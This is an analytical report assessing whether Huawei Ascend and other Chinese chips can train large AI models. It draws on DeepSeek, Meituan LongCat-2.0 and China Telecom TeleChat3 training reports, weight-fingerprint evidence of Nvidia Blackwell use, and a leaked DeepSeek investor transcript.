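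The team also found that communication took up 52% of the chips' running time before these improvements. Combining partial results took 25% of the total, and passing data from one stage of the model to the next took 19%. Messages between experts took only 8%, which supports the expectation that Huawei's tightly linked machines suit mixture-of-experts models. About a quarter of the computation time went on sparse attention, which DeepSeek uses to read only selected parts of a long text. These operations mostly moved data while the arithmetic units sat idle, so a model designed to save arithmetic can still run inefficiently on a particular chip.

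*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) covers reinforcement learning with the smaller V4-Flash. One program, vLLM-Ascend, generated the answers, and another updated the parameters. Both ran on Ascend chips, but they assigned different probabilities to the same tokens.

To find out why, the team ran the same text through both programs on 64 chips and compared the results layer by layer. Where the difference grew sharply, they gave that layer the same input in both programs and searched for the operation responsible. They found two errors. The programs applied a limit on the size of certain values inconsistently, and they used different levels of precision to store a correction used in choosing experts. Small errors like these can send a token to a different expert, after which the two calculations diverge further.

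After the repairs, the average gap in log-probability fell by 34% at the 400 token positions where it had been largest. The model's rewards collapsed at around the 130th update in the unrepaired run but kept improving through all 150 updates in the repaired one. That is only about 20 updates past the collapse, so it does not guarantee stability over a longer run. Nvidia users face similar mismatches. The Ascend work adds a method for tracing them, which the team has published as a tool for coding agents.

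T-Rex-V2 also revisits speculative decoding, which was one of Yu's problems. The team got it to work with V4-Flash, and it raised throughput on operations-research questions by 58–72% when the system handled one request at a time. The gain was less reliable with 32 simultaneous requests, and throughput fell on some runs with long documents.

The same paper suggests that AI could help with Ascend's software problems. The team gave coding agents 17 kernels from real workloads to speed up. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, made them 1.93 times as fast on average (geometric mean), although it more than doubled the speed of only seven. The search usually took 6 to 15 hours per kernel. These gains also suggest that the original software left a lot of performance unused.

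### Pre-training runs

The early large-scale evidence came from Huawei itself, which reported in 2025 that it had pre-trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. The run showed that thousands of the chips could train a large mixture-of-experts model together. But Huawei designed the chips, the software and the model, so the run was weak evidence that outside developers could do the same.

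Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is stronger evidence on that point. In the model card, *LongCat-2.0* (2026), which appeared about two weeks after the South China Morning Post reported that no such case was known among China's top models, Meituan said that it had carried out the full training run on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and learned from more than 35 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives the amount of computation:

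6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

Meituan did not name the chip, and outsiders disagree about what it was. "Superpod" resembles Huawei's own product name, but the M4 deployment on linked T-Head chips is a reminder that Huawei is not the only Chinese supplier of such systems. Suppose that each chip had a peak rate of 320 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second), roughly that of an Ascend 910B in 16-bit arithmetic, and ran at 30% utilisation:

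10²⁵ ÷ (320 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 1.2 million chip-days

A cluster of 50,000 chips would finish in 24 days if it never stopped. At the 40–75% uptime that Cunningham considered for LongCat-2.0, it would take 32 to 61 days.

The model card is a poor check on this estimate. It originally described the run as taking "millions of accelerator-hours", whereas the estimated 1.2 million chip-days is 29 million hours. If Meituan meant fewer than ten million hours, each chip must have averaged at least 280 TFLOPS. That is 87% of the assumed peak, which is not credible, but only 35% of a 910C's peak. Meituan later changed the unit to accelerator-days. Two million accelerator-days would imply an average of 58 TFLOPS per chip, or 18% of the assumed peak. An Ascend 910B at 30% utilisation and about 60% uptime would fit that figure, while a 910C would have to average only 7% of its peak.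 The change of unit therefore points towards a slower chip or a much less efficient run, but the card does not give enough information to tell which.

Meituan also left out how long the run lasted, what utilisation it achieved and how often the hardware failed. It did report "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes", meaning that training never went so badly wrong that engineers had to return to an earlier version of the model. That is good evidence of numerical stability, but a cluster can still lose a great deal of time to broken chips and restarts without any harm to the model.

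The June card describes LongCat-2.0's performance on coding and agentic tasks as strong but gives no scores for it or its rivals. This is too little evidence to conclude that it matches China's best models, let alone the best American ones.

China Telecom has trained a model of similar size. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained from start to finish on Ascend chips. The largest has 1.1 trillion parameters and was trained on 8,192 chips. Many of the team worked for Huawei. Before one large run, they compared the Ascend software with a version on different hardware and found that the results of the two differed after the backward pass. They traced the difference to an inconsistency in weight decay, a standard adjustment that keeps parameters small, and corrected it before starting the full run.

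They also found that a power-saving feature was slowing the Ascend chips down. Mixture-of-experts training involves many very short operations, which the feature treated as idle time, so it lowered the clock speed in the middle of training. Changing the firmware raised throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 chips. Isolating the training processes from other work on the host computers added 10–15% in large configurations. These problems had little to do with the chips' peak specifications, and other Ascend users may benefit from the same fixes. Liu and colleagues describe the final utilisation as high but give no figure, and they do not report how long the trillion-parameter run took.

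China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview reportedly used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. At 30% utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months, excluding downtime, so a run like LongCat-2.0's may not need 50,000 chips. ByteDance has reportedly trained a Seed-OSS model on domestic chips, and iFlytek has reportedly trained Spark-X2.6 on them.

The involvement of several developers is strong evidence that Chinese chips can complete a large pre-training run, but how efficiently they do so is much less clear. Even at equal utilisation, an Ascend delivers far less computation than a B300. Comparing costs requires the number of chips, the length of the run and the computation completed, and neither Meituan's card nor the TeleChat3 report gives all three. The runs are also smaller than the largest training efforts. LongCat-2.0 used about a tenth of the computation that California sets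 as its threshold for a frontier model, and less than half of what Cunningham estimates for Kimi K3.

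## What DeepSeek, Huawei and other Chinese firms have said and chosen

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but failed to complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The training problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch, according to reporting relayed in Investing.com's *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025).

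insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) lists the three faults that the newspaper's sources named: unstable chips, slower links between chips, and software inferior to Nvidia's. The first two do the most damage when thousands of chips must work in lockstep, so the story fits the usual explanation of why training is harder than inference.

The report relied on three unnamed people and concerned one laboratory's attempt with the chips and software of early 2025. Huawei's account of pre-training Pangu Ultra MoE dates from the same year. If both accounts are true, Huawei's engineers could already train a large model on Ascend chips by designing the model around them, but an outside laboratory could not yet train the model it wanted on schedule. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Huawei was probably having "growing pains" and would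 catch up in time.

DeepSeek kept preparing for domestic hardware. The Decoder notes that DeepSeek trained V3.1, released that August, with a variant of the FP8 number format that the company said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. The Ascend 950 fits that description.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. It had given Chinese chipmakers early access to the model and withheld it from Nvidia and AMD, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. Hours after the release, Huawei announced that its Ascend systems fully supported V4 and that its chips had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. Reuters' Eduardo Baptista pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its earlier V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips but did not say whether it had done the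 same with V4.

Huawei did not say which stage of V4-Flash's training its chips handled, and post-training can be done on a fairly small cluster. According to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026), a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs later post-trained the larger V4-Pro. Huawei's statement is therefore compatible with DeepSeek having pre-trained both versions entirely on Nvidia chips.

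The published weights (parameter values) of DeepSeek's V4 models also suggest that they were trained on Nvidia chips. Before pre-training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, describes searching about 6 trillion combinations of random seed and hardware layout for ones that reproduce these traces. V4-Flash matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, which have 148 processor cores, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. All four belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which requires a US licence for export to China.

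The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. In a search of that size, the best chance match should be about 8 sigma above random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models that Unemployment Labs traced to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

The match identifies the chips that generated the starting values. DeepSeek could in principle have moved the model to an Ascend cluster afterwards, but it had no obvious reason to. An earlier report also fits the simpler explanation that it stayed on the same chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays an account from unnamed sources that Blackwell chips passed inspection in foreign data centres before smugglers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China, where DeepSeek used it to develop a new model. DeepSeek most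 likely pre-trained V4 on Blackwell chips and used Ascend for some of V4-Flash's post-training.

Ascend mattered more to DeepSeek's plans for serving V4. Baptista reports that V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because DeepSeek lacked high-end computing capacity, and that DeepSeek said the price could fall sharply once Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers later in the year.

### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

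In July 2026 a transcript of a private meeting of about four hours between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked online. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite a Bloomberg report that the leak frustrated Liang and that DeepSeek then paused its next funding round. This suggests the transcript came from a real meeting, though it may still contain errors.

According to the transcript, DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which Liang equated with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. The excerpts in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) put the company's total computing power at about 20,000 "H-equivalents", most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. In its production estimates, Epoch AI counts the average Ascend made in 2026 as about 0.6 of an H100. At that rate, the 16,000 Huawei chips would make up a little under half of DeepSeek's total,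 if they had all been delivered and Liang had included them in that figure.

Liang predicted that within a year it would be clear that the software ecosystem for domestic chips was "completely" free of problems, though he acknowledged that people had considered the chips unusable. He said that AI can now write much of the code that once tied developers to CUDA, and that TileLang, a high-level language for writing kernels, makes it quick to rebuild Nvidia's software library. He considered production capacity the bottleneck for domestic chips.

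He was describing what he expected to happen. DeepSeek's live service on the 950DT has since provided good evidence that the chip can suffice for inference, but DeepSeek has published no comparable result for pre-training.

Liang also said that Huawei's 950 SuperPoD could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 at a somewhat higher price, though it would take four Huawei cards to match one Nvidia card, and they would arrive two years later. He estimated that Chinese models had only tens of billions of active parameters, while the largest current models had about 800 billion. To train one that large, he said, DeepSeek would need 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s, which would leave nothing for research. Cunningham's model supports the four-to-one ratio for inference but gives eight to ten to one for frontier training, which would raise the number of Huawei cards to between 400,000 and 500,000.

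Those 200,000 chips would be 63% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. At Cunningham's ratio, the job would take 400,000 to 500,000 chips, more than the year's expected output. By Liang's figures, then, DeepSeek cannot yet train the largest models, and he told the investors that it could not afford to.

Liang said he would write off Nvidia cards over five years but Huawei cards over three at most, because after that they would use too much electricity to be worth running. If the two systems cost the same for equal performance, a three-year life would make Huawei's hardware two-thirds more expensive per year. He also said that DeepSeek was buying the 950 to help Huawei improve its ecosystem, so the purchase is weaker evidence that the 950 was the best value available.

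DeepSeek may soon try again to train a model on Huawei chips, after failing with R2. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a report in STAR Market Daily, based on unnamed industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the 950 would be the core training hardware. V5 is still only a reported plan, as R2 once was. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They argue that the companies need each other because Huawei has no leading laboratory of its own to prove its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs. A success with V5 would be especially informative because the same laboratory failed with earlier Ascend chips.

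### Huawei's own division of labour

At the September 2026 session with journalists, Eric Xu described the 950PR as mainly for inference and the 950DT SuperPoD as mainly for training, though customers already use the 950DT for inference. In the Wallstreetcn transcript, he says the 950DT had performed very well in training tests, though he gives no results, and that he expected developers to train many models on it from 2027.

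Xu's timetable is more useful than his praise because it shows that the 950DT SuperPoD was not yet in volume supply. Chinese developers therefore almost certainly pre-trained the large models they released in 2026 on older Ascends, other domestic chips or Nvidia chips, so those runs are only indirect evidence about the 950DT.

Liao Heng, the HiSilicon scientist, said that software had been the first obstacle when he was asked what developers had wanted Huawei to improve. Two years earlier, researchers were used to writing models in PyTorch, a popular programming framework, and running them through CUDA. Newer models contain so many small, specialised operations that PyTorch alone no longer runs them efficiently, according to Liao, so leading laboratories write large custom kernels in newer languages. If they have to write this code anyway, CUDA's ready-made library matters less. This is consistent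 with Liang's account and with DeepSeek's published Ascend code. But the argument applies best to laboratories with strong kernel engineers, and Huawei has an interest in telling customers that switching has become easy.

Xu also said that Ascend still had gaps compared with its competitors and that customers chose it partly for geopolitical reasons and to avoid depending on a single supplier. These admissions are more credible than the claim about tests because they run against Huawei's commercial interest.

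### What companies buy and use

Chinese firms' hardware choices are harder to fake than their statements. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 used Western hardware. This is strong evidence of what developers preferred then, but it doesn't settle the situation in late 2026, because the count ends before the Ascend 950 existed and before Meituan trained LongCat-2.0.

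Sales within China have since shifted toward domestic chips, as *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July. Xu said in September that Ascend alone had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. But market share does not measure suitability for training, because a company can buy thousands of domestic chips to answer users' requests and still do all its pre-training on Nvidia's. Xu also conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Figures for sales in China would miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and companies may use those chips for their most important training runs.

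ByteDance is pursuing both domestic and Nvidia chips. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) reports that companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about Ascend 950 orders after V4 came out. ByteDance also reportedly plans to train larger models on later domestic chips, but Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwell chips going into a Malaysian data centre for its use. MiniMax's M4 also runs on domestic chips, although the weights of M3, released in June, match Blackwell. MiniMax's founder has named computing power as the main limit on M4, but this complaint is about quantity and applies whichever chips the company uses.

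Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a Chinese firm choosing Nvidia for a leading model. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that, according to the US government, Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to train its models. K3's weights also match the GB200 or GB300, which matters because American officials have a policy to defend and their word alone would be weak evidence.

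Cost could explain Moonshot's decision even if Ascend chips could do the job. Unemployment Labs estimates that K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and that the largest such cluster would cost $150 million to $200 million. Cunningham estimates that a 90-day run on 950DTs would take about 27,000 chips. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, they would cost $540 million before servers and networking. Even if training in FP8 halved the number of Ascends, they would still cost more than the Nvidia cluster. It is also far easier to smuggle or rent a few thousand Nvidia chips than to get tens of thousands of Ascends from a supplier that has sold out.

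The US and Chinese governments both distort these choices. US export controls make Nvidia's best chips scarce and legally risky. Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Ascend. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that Beijing had warned companies against buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and insideHPC cites reports that the authorities were also asking companies to justify buying American chips. A company that trains on Ascend may therefore be doing so because it has no alternative or wants to please officials.

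Moonshot and DeepSeek apparently trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips despite legal risk, political displeasure and awkward supply routes, so they must have expected a large advantage. Their choice is good evidence that Nvidia's chips were better or cheaper for the work, though it does not prove that Ascend chips would have failed.

Companies also decide which hardware to disclose. DeepSeek and Moonshot both said they used Nvidia's older H800 for earlier models, but DeepSeek made no comparable disclosure when it released V4. Developers have good reason to stay silent about smuggled chips and can expect praise for announcing that they trained on domestic ones, so public announcements probably exaggerate the domestic share of training.

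The weights give a partial check on this bias. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell. LongCat-2.0 showed no Nvidia fingerprint, which is consistent with Meituan's account of training on domestic chips. A missing fingerprint is weaker evidence than a match, though, because a developer could generate the starting values in a way the method does not recognise.
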